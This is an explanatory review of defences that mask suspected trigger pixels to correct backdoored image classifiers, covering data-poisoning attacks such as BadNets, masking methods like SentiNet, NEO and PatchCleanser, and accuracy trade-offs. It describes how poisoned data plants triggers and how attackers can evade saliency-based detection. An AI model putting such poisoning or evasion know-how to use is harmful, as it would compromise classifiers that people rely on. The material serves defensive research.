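# Masking suspected trigger pixels at inference time to correct backdoored image classifiers, and what it costs in accuracy

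## Backdoors, triggers and correction at inference time

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor, which some papers call a Trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier during training. When an image contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, the classifier returns the attacker's chosen label, called the target label, whatever else the image shows. On all other images, it performs about as well as a classifier without a backdoor.

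One way to handle a backdoored classifier is to leave it unchanged and alter the images it receives. The defence looks for the pixels that seem responsible for the prediction, covers them with something harmless and runs the classifier again. This is called correction at inference time because inference is the stage at which a trained model labels new images. Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2023, a few years after the first backdoor attacks.

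### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Most later work starts from the recipe in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker copies a random subset of the training images, stamps a small pattern on the copies, changes their labels to the target label and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual. The network's architecture stays the same, and the backdoor is stored in the ordinary weights.

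This works because training lowers a single loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels in the training set. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write this loss as the sum of one part from the honest images and one from the poisoned images. A model can make both parts small by classifying normally and letting the stamp override everything else. The stamp is also easy to learn because it is the one feature all the poisoned images share.

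Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small group of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in clean digits. They ran the attack for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% error of a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested only on clean digits would not notice the backdoor. At most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger failed to get the target label.

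They then tested US road signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network classified 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

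In *BadNets*, the victim either pays an outsider to train the model or downloads one already trained. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker can also publish poisoned images and wait for someone to collect them, because developers build large datasets from anonymous sources on the web. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition, with black-framed glasses as the trigger, that poisoned roughly one training image in 10,000 and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

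A formula for the triggered image makes the rest easier to follow. In slightly different letters, it is the one that Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, use:

x_t = (1 − b) * x + b * t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger's pattern, drawn on a canvas of the same size, and the asterisk means multiplication pixel by pixel. The remaining term, b, is the trigger's mask: a grid with a 1 wherever the trigger sits and a 0 everywhere else. Where b is 0 the formula returns the original pixel. Where b is 1 it returns the trigger's pixel, and nothing of the original survives there. (The defence has a mask of its own, the set of pixels that it replaces. The defender never sees b and has to guess it.)

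CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32, or 1,024 pixels. For a white 3 by 3 patch in the bottom right corner, b is 1 in the last three rows of the last three columns. The patch changes nine pixels, or 0.9% of the image, and leaves the other 1,015 unchanged. Nearly all the evidence for the true label is therefore still in the image, but the classifier does not use it. An attacker can succeed with even fewer pixels. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 5% of the training images with a 2 by 2 patch, and every triggered test image was then classified as the target label.

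The same formula also covers triggers that are not confined to a patch. If b is 0.2 at every pixel, the trigger is a faint overlay on the whole image, so no clean pixels remain for the classifier to use.

### Four responses to a backdoor

A defender can clean the training data, repair the model, reject suspicious inputs or correct them.

Cleaning means finding the poisoned images and dropping them before training. It requires the training set, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. Repairing means changing the trained network, for instance by removing the neurons that respond to the trigger or by training it further on clean images. This requires access to the weights and, for many methods, images known to be clean. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods apply only after training. According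 to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the US research programme began by detecting backdoored models and later gave more weight to mitigation, which remains difficult.

Rejection and correction both leave the model unchanged and act on each image as it arrives. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, lists them as separate kinds of inference-stage defence. A rejecting defence flags an image as suspicious and refuses to classify it. A correcting defence must return the true label, which is much harder. Correction doesn't strictly need a detector. As Guo and colleagues note, a defender can process every image as though it carried a trigger, provided that the processing does little harm to clean images. Such processing is usually called purification, whether it changes a few pixels or the whole image.

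Correction makes sense when the other three responses are out of reach. Retraining and repair drop out if the model belongs to someone else and is reachable only through an interface. Abad and colleagues make this point about closed commercial models, which the customer can neither inspect nor control. Rejection drops out when the system needs an answer at once. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, one of the first defences to remove and refill the suspected region, use the example of a self-driving car in front of a stop sign with a sticker on it. The car can't discard the image and wait for a better one; it has to brake or not. (The example is still hypothetical. Gu and colleagues tested a photograph of a sign, not a moving car.)

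If a person can review the doubtful cases, rejecting suspect images is probably better than correcting them, because a bad correction gives the image a wrong label without any warning.

### Clean accuracy, recovered accuracy and attack success rate

Three numbers describe how well a correcting defence works, all of them measured with the defence switched on:

- Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly.
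- Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their true label.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that get the target label.

The names vary. Recovered accuracy is "poison accuracy" in *SemPurify* and "robust accuracy" in *BackdoorBench*, and neither term is self-explanatory.

It is tempting to treat the last two measures as mirror images, so that a fall in attack success must mean a rise in restored labels. It need not, because a triggered image can also end up with some third label that is neither true nor the attacker's. Suppose 100 stop signs carry a trigger whose target label is "speed limit", and two imaginary defences produce these results:

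| | "Speed limit" (target) | "Stop" (true) | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence that covers the patch | 5 | 88 | 7 |
| Defence that smears the whole image | 1 | 36 | 63 |

Smearing gives a lower attack success rate than covering the patch (1% against 5%), but it leaves the classifier wrong on about 64 signs out of 100, compared with about 12 for covering. Attack success rate counts only errors that produce the attacker's chosen label, so even a model that answered "yield" to every image would have a rate of zero.

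Published results contain gaps just as wide. Yu and colleagues tested ShrinkPad, an older defence that shrinks the image and pads the border, on CIFAR-10 images with a faint overlay as the trigger. Attack success fell from 100% to 0.56%, but only 36.85% of the triggered images got their true label back, and clean accuracy dropped from about 88% to 59%. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) reports a more extreme result for ShrinkPad on German road signs, against the SIG attack, which spreads a faint signal over the image. Attack success was 0%, but only because the classifier no longer worked: recovered accuracy was 3.8% and clean accuracy 8.6%. Some of that collapse must come from the settings or the network rather than from shrinking itself, since Sun and colleagues ran ShrinkPad on the same road-sign dataset and kept clean accuracy above 92%.

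Wu and colleagues give the rule that attack success rate and recovered accuracy add up to at most 1. The gap below 1 is the share of triggered images for which the defence disarmed the trigger but failed to restore the correct label. Across their experiments, this gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with 10 to Tiny ImageNet with 200. They infer that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more wrong ones. That is plausible, but ordinary error must account for part of the gap, because even without a backdoor their main network classifies only 58% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly.

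The rule holds only if the test excludes images that already belong to the target class, as Guo and colleagues do when they define attack success. Not every paper excludes them. With no defence, Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 and a recovered accuracy of 10%. The two can add up to more than 100% only if some images count towards both, which happens when an image's true label is the target label. In a ten-class dataset, that is about a tenth of the images. A recovered accuracy of 10% in such a table therefore means that the defence has recovered nothing.

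In their review, Abad and colleagues found that papers reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences presented at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%, respectively. Their list of common measures of task performance does not include recovered accuracy.

### What the defender may know

Claims about correction depend on what the defender has to work with, and papers differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

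Defenses differ in how much access to the model they assume. A white-box defender can read the weights and the activity inside the network, which Doan and colleagues use to find the suspicious region. A black-box defender can only submit images and see the output, which may be a score for each class or just a label. Sun and colleagues assume the most restrictive case, in which the model returns only the label, so the defender can't see whether a change to the image made the model less confident.

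Black-box defenders still have some outside resources. Sun and colleagues use no images from the task itself, but they do use a publicly available pretrained network that fills in missing parts of pictures. Yu and colleagues assume a separate image-tagging model that the attacker hasn't tampered with. The papers disagree about whether defenders have clean data. Abad and colleagues treat a clean set of held-out images as a standard assumption, and Doan and colleagues allow themselves clean, unlabelled images for building the defence, arguing that these are easy to collect. Yu and colleagues rule out clean images from the task.

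The defender usually knows nothing about a given image beyond its pixels. The image may not carry a trigger, and the model may not have a backdoor. A correcting defence therefore has to handle clean images as well. In most deployments nearly all images are clean, so a small drop in clean accuracy can introduce more errors than the defence corrects.

Defences typically claim to assume no knowledge of the trigger. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, assumes that the defender doesn't know the trigger's pattern, size or location, or even whether there is one. Defences that mask pixels nevertheless make one substantial assumption, that the trigger is local, meaning confined to a small region of the image. Sun and colleagues state this explicitly and restrict their work to such triggers. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose another kind of trigger,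 and Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of proposed defences consider an attacker who adapts in this way.

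## How covering a trigger restores the correct label

Since a patch trigger leaves most of the evidence for the true label in the image, the classifier can fall back on that evidence once a defence replaces the pixels of the patch. The replacement follows a formula much like the attack's own:

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * v

This time, x is the input image, with or without a trigger, and m is the defence's mask, which is 1 at every pixel to be replaced. The neutral value v could be 0 for black, for example. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) write the same rule pixel by pixel in *Beyond Small Patches*, but with reconstructed content in place of v.

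If the mask covers every pixel of the trigger, the masked image x' is identical to the one the same mask would produce from the clean photograph, so the classifier must give both the same label. Recovered accuracy with such a mask therefore equals the classifier's accuracy on clean images with the same pixels masked. A masking defence is unlikely to do much better than that.

An imperfect mask can still restore the correct label, but it must hide enough of the trigger that the target label no longer has the highest score, and leave enough of the object visible that the true label does. A larger mask is more likely to hide enough of the trigger, but also more likely to hide too much of the object.

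### A toy example in class scores

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the label with the highest score. Suppose a clean photograph scores 6 for its true class, 1 for the attacker's target class and 3 for a third class that looks a little like the true one. The trigger adds 9 to the target's score.

| Image | True class | Target class | Third class | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
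| Clean | 6 | 1 | 3 | True |
| Triggered | 6 | 10 | 3 | Target |
| Triggered, mask on the trigger | 6 | 1 | 3 | True |
| Triggered, mask on part of the object | 4 | 10 | 3 | Target |
| Triggered, mask on the trigger and most of the object | 2 | 1 | 3 | Third |

A mask that misses the trigger can take 2 points from the true class, which widens the target's lead from 4 points to 6. The last row meets only the first condition, so the attack fails but the label is still wrong.

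A mask can restore the correct label without covering the whole trigger. If every part of the trigger contributed equally, hiding a fraction f of it would leave the target class with 1 + 9(1 − f) points, which is less than the true class's 6 once f exceeds 4/9. If the mask also lowered the true class's score by 2 points, it would have to hide more than two thirds of the trigger. Real networks don't add up scores this simply, and a black square can shift the scores by itself, but the example is close enough to explain most of the results below.

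It also explains a warning from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. Their defence replaces one region of the image at a time and checks whether the label changes. A change doesn't prove that the region held a trigger, because hiding most of the object changes the label of a clean image too. They skip any region larger than a quarter of the image because it probably holds the main object. On CIFAR-10, attack success was about 2% with limits of 20% to 30%. It was 7.5% with a limit of 10%, because the defence then skipped some regions containing triggers, and 8.5% with no limit.

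### The black-square defence

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) reports the simplest real test of the idea, covering both vision transformers and convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and uses a mechanism called attention to let each patch draw information from all the others. Convolutional networks, the older design, use small filters that each process only a neighbourhood of the image.

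A hidden-trigger attack is harder to defend against than the one in *BadNets* because the model never sees the trigger in training. The poisoned images carry correct labels and look normal. The attacker changes a picture from the target class very slightly, until the network's internal features for it resemble those of a picture from another class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on. Training on such pictures ties the trigger to the target class. The attacker reveals the trigger only after the victim has deployed the model.

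Subramanya and colleagues used ten randomly chosen pairs of source and target classes, such as mountain bike and iPod, from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each pair, they added 600 poisoned images (0.05% of the dataset) and trained only the network's final layer. The trigger was a 30 by 30 pixel square, which covers just under 2% of a 224 by 224 image, a common input size for these networks.

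The defence runs each image through the network twice. The first pass gives a label and a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each part of the image contributed to that label. The defence then paints a black square on the image where the map peaks, and the second pass gives the final label. The square was the same size as the trigger, so the defender had to know roughly how large the trigger was. The second pass doubles the inference time.

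The next table gives averages over the ten pairs. Overlap is the area that the square and the trigger share, divided by the total area they cover, so it is 0 when they don't intersect and 1 when they match exactly.

| Network | Attack success, before and after | Recovered accuracy, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 61.4% → 16.4% | 21.4% → 66.0% | 79.04% → 76.94% | 0.47 |
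| CaiT (transformer) | 81.6% → 31.0% | 5.8% → 56.8% | 81.72% → 74.20% | 0.66 |
| PatchConv (convolutional, with attention at the end) | 38.4% → 14.4% | 44.8% → 67.0% | 80.26% → 76.00% | 0.27 |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 55.0% → 49.0% | not reported | 71.59% → 58.95% | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 41.8% → 42.6% | not reported | 66.67% → 55.37% | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 34.8% → 37.2% | not reported | 73.94% → 63.53% | 0.039 |

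Masking part of the image with a single black square tripled the share of triggered images that ViT-Base labeled correctly and lowered its clean accuracy by about 2 points. On ResNet50, the same method lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and did not stop any attacks.

The "before" figures for CaiT come from *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024), the later conference version. The 2022 version gave CaiT's clean accuracy before the defence as 85.3%, which made the loss 11 points. The revised figure reduces the loss to 7.5 points, still the largest among the networks with attention.

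Results for individual pairs varied considerably around the averages. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each average attack success rate is based on about 500 images, 50 for each pair. On ViT-Base, attack success fell from 84% to 6% for electric locomotives that the attacker wanted labelled as tiger beetles, but only from 68% to 30% for the mountain bike and iPod pair. Accuracy on clean images dropped from 92% to 70% for unicycles but rose slightly for electric locomotives.

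### Why the square worked on transformers

Overlap accounts for most of the contrast. For two squares of equal size, an overlap of 0.47 means that one hides about 64% of the other, and an overlap of 0.039 means about 7%. In the toy example the target loses its lead at 44%. (These are averages, and in practice the square probably hit some triggers squarely and missed others.)

On ResNet50, the square usually missed the trigger and often covered part of the object instead, as in the fourth row of the toy table. The clearest case is mountain bikes, where the defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 74% to 38% and increased the share of triggered images classified as iPods from 42% to 62%. Across all ten pairs, the equivalent share rose on average from 34.8% to 37.2%, a difference of about a dozen images that could be chance.

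Overlap explains less among the networks with attention. CaiT had the best overlap, yet its attack success rate was still 31%, about twice that of PatchConv, whose overlap was less than half as large. CaiT was also the network most susceptible to the attack, so a smaller remnant of the trigger may have been enough to cause a misclassification.

Subramanya and colleagues suspect that attention lets a few patches dominate a transformer's prediction. This would explain why the peak of the map finds the trigger in transformers but misses it in convolutional networks, and would also make transformers easier to attack. Across three attacks without any defence, average attack success was 57.6% on ViT-Base and between about 40% and 44% on the three convolutional networks. When they replaced the attention layers of a smaller transformer with simpler ones and trained it from scratch, average attack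 success fell from 51% to 37%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 78% to 73%.

*DetectViT* (2026) reports that in some patch attacks on transformers, all the heads (the units that compute attention in parallel) converged on the trigger. They did not when the trigger was blended into the image. These findings fit the black-square results, but some attacks on transformers optimise the trigger to draw attention, whereas Subramanya and colleagues used randomly generated squares.

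The failure on convolutional networks is probably narrower than it first seems. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that none of three saliency methods brought attack success on ResNet18 below 42%, and attributes this to the architecture. But earlier defences, including that of Doan and colleagues, did find triggers in convolutional networks with saliency maps, and those attacks left the trigger visible in the training data. The black-square results establish that the maps miss hidden triggers in convolutional networks with a retrained final layer.

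### The images that get neither label

With the defence on, ViT-Base gave 66% of the triggered images their true label and 16.4% the target label. The other 17.6% got some third label. That share was already 17.2% before the defence, so the black square, which caused this kind of error in the last row of the toy table, probably explains few of the errors here. Attack success fell by 45 points and recovered accuracy rose by 44.6 points, so on balance nearly everything the attacker lost went to the true label. PatchConv and CaiT show much the same pattern.

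Most of the labels that are neither correct nor the target are probably ordinary mistakes. ViT-Base correctly classifies only 77.4% of clean, unmasked source-class images, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes resemble one another. That figure is a better baseline for the defence than 100%, and relative to it, the black square restored about 85% of the accuracy that could be recovered. The larger failure is that 16.4% of images still got the target label, presumably because the square missed the trigger or left too much of it visible.

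### The size of the square

A defender who doesn't know the size of the trigger has to guess how large a mask to use. Subramanya and colleagues tried square masks from 10 by 10 to 70 by 70 pixels against a 30 by 30 trigger. Attack success was lowest when the two sizes matched, and it stayed below the undefended rate at nearly every mask size. Accuracy on clean source-class images changed little throughout.

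The weaker results for small squares are easy to understand, since a 10 by 10 square can hide at most a ninth of the trigger. The results for large squares are more puzzling, because a 70 by 70 square hides everything that a 30 by 30 square around the same point does, so it should disarm the trigger at least as often. Subramanya and colleagues call the result expected and don't explain it. The larger square may remove so much of the object that even a remnant of the trigger determines the label, or the big black area may itself disturb the scores. A wrong guess about size weakens the defence but doesn't make it useless.

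### Training with blocked regions

The square lowers accuracy on clean images because the saliency map usually peaks on the object, so the square covers part of it. To reduce this loss, Subramanya and colleagues found the region most responsible for each image's label during training, blacked it out and trained the network on the result. A network trained this way has to rely on more of the object, so covering one part lowers its accuracy less.

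With the defence on at test time, this modestly improved ViT-Base's results, raising accuracy on clean source-class images from 73.2% to 76.4% and cutting attack success from 16.4% to 12.6%. The 2024 version adds a variant for transformers, which process images as patches. It drops the patches covering the region instead of painting them black, so the network isn't trained on unnatural black squares. With the defence on, attack success fell to 8% and accuracy on clean source-class images reached 82.67%. These figures are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones, because they probably come from a different set of pairs. An average over ten classes of 50 images each would be a multiple of 0.2%, and 82.67% is not.

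Training with blocked regions changes the model, however, so it is open only to a defender who controls the training run.

### Later tests

An independent replication supports the result for patches and shows where it ends. Li (2024), in *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, ran the black square as a baseline for another defence. The network was a small vision transformer, and the three datasets were CIFAR-10, German road signs and Tiny ImageNet. Two of the eleven attacks put a visible patch in the lower right corner:

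| Dataset | White corner patch: attack success | Grid-pattern corner patch: attack success | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% → 34.7% | 100% → 12.6% | about 0.2 points |
| German road signs | 95.7% → 29.1% | 100% → 22.0% | 0.9 to 2.2 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.5% → 54.4% | 100% → 7.6% | 1.3 to 1.5 points |

These attacks were much stronger than the hidden-trigger ones, but the square still cut their success rate by about half to nine tenths. Accuracy on clean images again fell only slightly. Li doesn't report recovered accuracy, so we don't know how many images got their true label once the attack failed.

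The square barely reduced the success of the other nine attacks. Their success rate stayed above 98% in every case but one, an attack on Tiny ImageNet, where it stayed at 68%. Subramanya and colleagues had found a similar but less extreme result with WaNet, an attack that warps the whole image slightly. The square lowered WaNet's success rate from 41.8% to 36.0%, compared with 39.6% for a randomly placed square. The success rate of an attack that used a faint cartoon overlay fell from 86% to 65.2%.

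Two papers tested the defence against triggers made of several patches. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), the backdoor activates when at least two of three small triggers are present. If the attacker stamps exactly two, a square that covers either one can block the backdoor, and average attack success was only 14.38%, with little loss of clean accuracy. If the attacker stamps all three, covering one leaves two, which is enough to activate the backdoor. *PASTA* (2026) describes a backdoor that any one of several identical patches can activate, in a network trained so that the trigger draws no unusual attention. Against the black square, the average attack success rate was 61.22% with one patch and 100% with ten.

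The toy example predicts the result with ten patches. Two copies of the trigger, each adding 9 points, raise the target class's score to 19. Hiding one copy lowers that score to 10, which is still higher than the true class's 6.

To mask more than one place, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy test each region separately, then combine all the regions that changed the label into one mask and replace them together. On CIFAR-10, this reduces attack success from 97.17% to 3.30% for a 3 by 3 patch, with a drop of about 4 points in clean accuracy, and from 91.56% to 3.45% for two separate triggers. They do not report recovered accuracy in their comparison with other defences. They acknowledge that the method misses two triggers when each is strong enough to produce the target label alone, because hiding either one leaves the label unchanged.

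## How the suspected pixels are found

The black square worked where it landed on the trigger and mostly failed where it didn't, so a masking defence's success depends on how it chooses which pixels to cover. Methods for choosing them fall into two families. The first uses the model's internals to work out which part of the image produced the label, which is quick but requires white-box access. The second only queries the model, covering part of the image and checking whether the label changes. This works on a model behind an interface but can take thousands of queries per image.

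### Grad-CAM

The usual tool for reading a convolutional network is Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced as a way to explain a network's predictions to people. It starts from the network's feature maps. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of these, and each map is a small grid of numbers recording how strongly one filter's pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer and goes through six steps:

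1. Run the image through the network and take the score of the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every number in every feature map, meaning how fast the score would rise if that number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
5. Set negative totals to zero, because they mark places that count against the class.
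6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, scale it to run from 0 to 1, and put every pixel above a threshold in the mask.

Write s for the predicted class's score, A_k for feature map number k and Z for the number of cells in a map. Steps 2 to 5 are then:

w_k = (1/Z) * Σ_ij ∂s/∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k w_k * A_k)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each 2 by 2. The first responds to the trigger, with a 4 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere. The second responds to the object, with a 3 in the top left, a 1 in the top right and bottom left, and 0 in the bottom right. The predicted class is the attacker's target, and the averaged gradients are 0.5 for the first map and −0.2 for the second. The weighted sum is 2 in the bottom right and negative everywhere else, so only the bottom right cell is kept. The defence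 then masks the bottom right quarter of the image, although the trigger may occupy only nine pixels of it.

Real maps are coarse for the same reason. A ResNet50 shrinks a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid by its last convolutional layer, so each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid smooths the edges of the blocks but adds no detail. The averaging in step 3 also discards where in the image a filter matters to the score and keeps only how much it matters.

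The threshold is a matter of judgement. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) kept everything above 15% of the map's peak, while Doan and colleagues let the user adjust the threshold to the task. When Sun and colleagues tested Doan's defence, they tried thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and had to search for the best layer to read, because both choices changed the results considerably.

The method used to compute the map also matters. Sun and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with two refinements of it, XGradCAM and GradCAM++, to cope with more complex networks. On CIFAR-10, with a small network of six convolutional layers, recovered accuracy was 90.0% with XGradCAM and 91.2% with GradCAM++. With the deeper VGG16, it was 45.7% and 77.5%, respectively. The rest of the defence was the same, so most of the gap on VGG16 must come from differences in which pixels the maps highlighted.

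### Attention maps

A vision transformer's attention weights can also provide the map. A common version of the network divides a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and adds a class token, which collects information from the patches and is used to compute the label. In each layer, attention gives the class token a weight for every patch. These 196 weights form a heatmap when arranged in the same grid.

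Each cell of an attention map covers 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the area of a Grad-CAM cell on ResNet50. Unlike Grad-CAM, the raw map needs no gradients, because an ordinary run of the network produces the attention weights. But the weights show where the network took its information from, not which class that information supported, so the raw map is the same for every label. Some methods therefore multiply the weights by gradients of the predicted class's score. The defender also has to decide how to combine the weights from a transformer's many layers, each of which has several attention heads. The good overlap between square and trigger on transformers suggests that these maps are sharp enough to locate the trigger.

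### What SentiNet did with the region

A heatmap has a peak for every image, whether or not the image contains a trigger. On a clean photograph of a stop sign, the peak will probably be on the sign, so the peak alone can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary object. To tell them apart, SentiNet cut out the highlighted region and tested it on other images.

The method first had to trim the region, because the heatmap can cover more than the trigger. In the toy example, if the object's map had a weight of 0.2 instead of −0.2, the top left cell would reach 30% of the peak and a 15% threshold would include it. Chou and colleagues show a real case from face recognition, in which the heatmap covered both the trigger and the face. They split the image into segments, classified each segment separately and noted the most confident labels other than the predicted one (two of them, for ImageNet).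 They then computed a Grad-CAM mask for each of those labels and subtracted it from the mask of the predicted class. This left mostly the part that supported only the suspicious label.

SentiNet then pasted this region onto a set of clean images and counted how many switched to the suspicious label. A trigger switches the label of almost any image, whereas a small piece of an ordinary object rarely does. A large piece can cause errors just by covering what is underneath, so SentiNet repeated the test with random noise in place of the region's content and recorded the model's confidence. If the model stayed confident with the noise but misclassified the images with the original content, the content had caused the errors. SentiNet fitted a simple classifier to these two measurements, using clean images only, and flagged the outliers.

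On average, this caught 96.22% of attacks and passed 95.36% of clean images. The attacks included poisoned networks, networks whose weights an attacker had edited, and adversarial patches, which are patterns an attacker designs to fool a model without tampering with its training.

SentiNet detected attacks but did not correct the label, though Chou and colleagues noted that classifying the image without the suspected region might recover the true class. Doan and colleagues took that step in *Februus*, adopting SentiNet's use of Grad-CAM.

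Chou and colleagues also tried seven attacks aimed at SentiNet's own components. They concluded that a patch inconspicuous enough to escape the saliency map was too weak to work on most images. However, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can train a model to keep the trigger out of the map. A defender who didn't train the model therefore can't treat a normal-looking map as evidence that an image is clean.

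### Covering the image piece by piece

Methods that only query the model avoid this problem because they test whether the label changes when some pixels are hidden. *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes an early one called NEO. It places a small solid rectangle, the trigger blocker, on the image and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, the blocker may have covered a trigger, and the new label may be the true one.

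The blocker's colour should differ from the trigger's, because a yellow blocker on a yellow Post-it note would leave the trigger in place. NEO sorts the image's pixels into three clusters by colour and uses the centre of the largest cluster as the blocker's colour. A small trigger is unlikely to share this dominant colour.

The simplest search would slide the blocker over every position. A b × b pixel blocker fits into an n × n pixel image at (n − b + 1)² positions, which is 900 for a 3 × 3 blocker on a CIFAR-10 image and 38,025 for a 30 × 30 blocker on a 224 × 224 image. A standard vision transformer was measured at 16.7 milliseconds per run on one graphics card. At that speed, the larger search would take more than ten minutes per image.

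NEO instead tries up to 400 random positions. Udeshi and colleagues estimate that about 100 should be enough to cover a trigger almost completely. That looks optimistic for very small triggers, because 400 random placements of a 3 by 3 blocker on a CIFAR-10 image have only about a 36% chance of hitting any one exact position. However, partial cover may be enough, and if NEO misses the trigger in one image, it can still find it in a later one. NEO relies on the trigger being in the same place in every image, so it searches each new image until it has found the trigger once, then checks only that position. This shortcut wouldn't work if an attacker moved the trigger around.

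As with SentiNet, a changed label is only grounds for suspicion. Suppose the blocker changes the label from 7 to 2. NEO then pastes the covered pixels onto clean images of class 2. If most of those images are now classified as 7, NEO has found a trigger. Otherwise, the blocker merely hid something important, and NEO keeps the original label.

Udeshi and colleagues ran NEO on a stream of 500 US road sign images, 50 of which contained a trigger. The blocker alone changed the label of 40 triggered images and 15 clean ones. The pasting test, with a threshold of 80%, reduced the false alarms to 8 and the real detections to 38. Detection rates were 86% for the face model and 100% for the handwritten digit model. The pasting test requires the defender to have labelled clean images from the task.

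Sun and colleagues object that the search space is too large at common image sizes and that an irregularly shaped trigger can still work when the blocker hides only part of it. Their defence instead uses a generative model to help score patches.

*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) describes a query test that takes less computation. The test drops random patches from each image and measures how often the label changes. On vision transformers, dropping a few patches sharply cut the success of patch triggers, while accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and road signs fell only slightly even with almost half the image gone. Convolutional networks did not show this contrast. The test can separate triggered images from clean ones, but it does not locate the trigger, so it gives the defender no mask.

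### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) searches the whole image with a few dozen masks and, for some images, proves that the result is correct. The method was designed to defend against adversarial patches, but it needs only the model's labels and applies equally to triggers.

It saves queries by using masks larger than the patch. If the masks are m pixels wide and each starts s pixels after the last, they leave no gaps for a patch of width p as long as

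m = p + s − 1

For a 224 by 224 image, a 30 by 30 patch and six mask positions along each side, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 62. This means 36 masks replace 38,025 blocker positions, and at least one mask always covers the whole patch. But each mask hides about 8% of the image to remove a patch that takes up less than 2%.

In the first round, the defence applies each mask on its own and collects 36 labels. If they all agree, as they usually do for a clean image, it returns that label.

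Suppose a stop sign carries a trigger in the bottom right corner of the photograph and the target label is "speed limit". Only the corner mask covers the trigger, so the first round gives 35 votes for "speed limit" and one for "stop". The majority is wrong, but the defence has no information about where the trigger is, so it checks the dissenting label by keeping that mask in place and adding each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one. The first mask already covers the trigger, so all the results should be "stop". Under the agreement rule, the defence returns a dissenting label if every second mask gives that same label.

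A dissenting mask can also be wrong, since one that hides most of the sign but leaves the trigger visible might produce "yield". When the second round reaches the corner mask, that mask removes the trigger and the label will probably change. If it does, the results disagree and the defence discards "yield". If no dissenting label survives, the defence returns the majority label from the first round.

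### What the certificate guarantees

Double masking is guaranteed to return the true label if some mask in the set covers the entire patch and the model correctly classifies the clean version of the image under every possible pair of masks. The guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

The proof goes through the three ways in which the procedure can end:

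- A unanimous first round can't be wrong, because the mask that covers the patch gives the true label.
- A wrong dissenting label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the true label, which breaks the unanimity.
- A wrong majority label can't be returned by default, because the mask that covers the patch would then be a dissenter, would pass the second round and would end the procedure first.

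This argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it also holds for a backdoored model. But the second condition can be checked only on a clean image whose true label is known. With 36 masks, the check covers 666 masked versions of each image. The defender runs it on a labelled test set, and the share of images that pass, called certified accuracy, is a lower limit on recovered accuracy for that set. The defender can't use it to determine whether the label given to a particular new image is right. The guarantee no longer holds if the trigger is larger than the defender assumed, or if its pieces are too far apart for one mask to cover.

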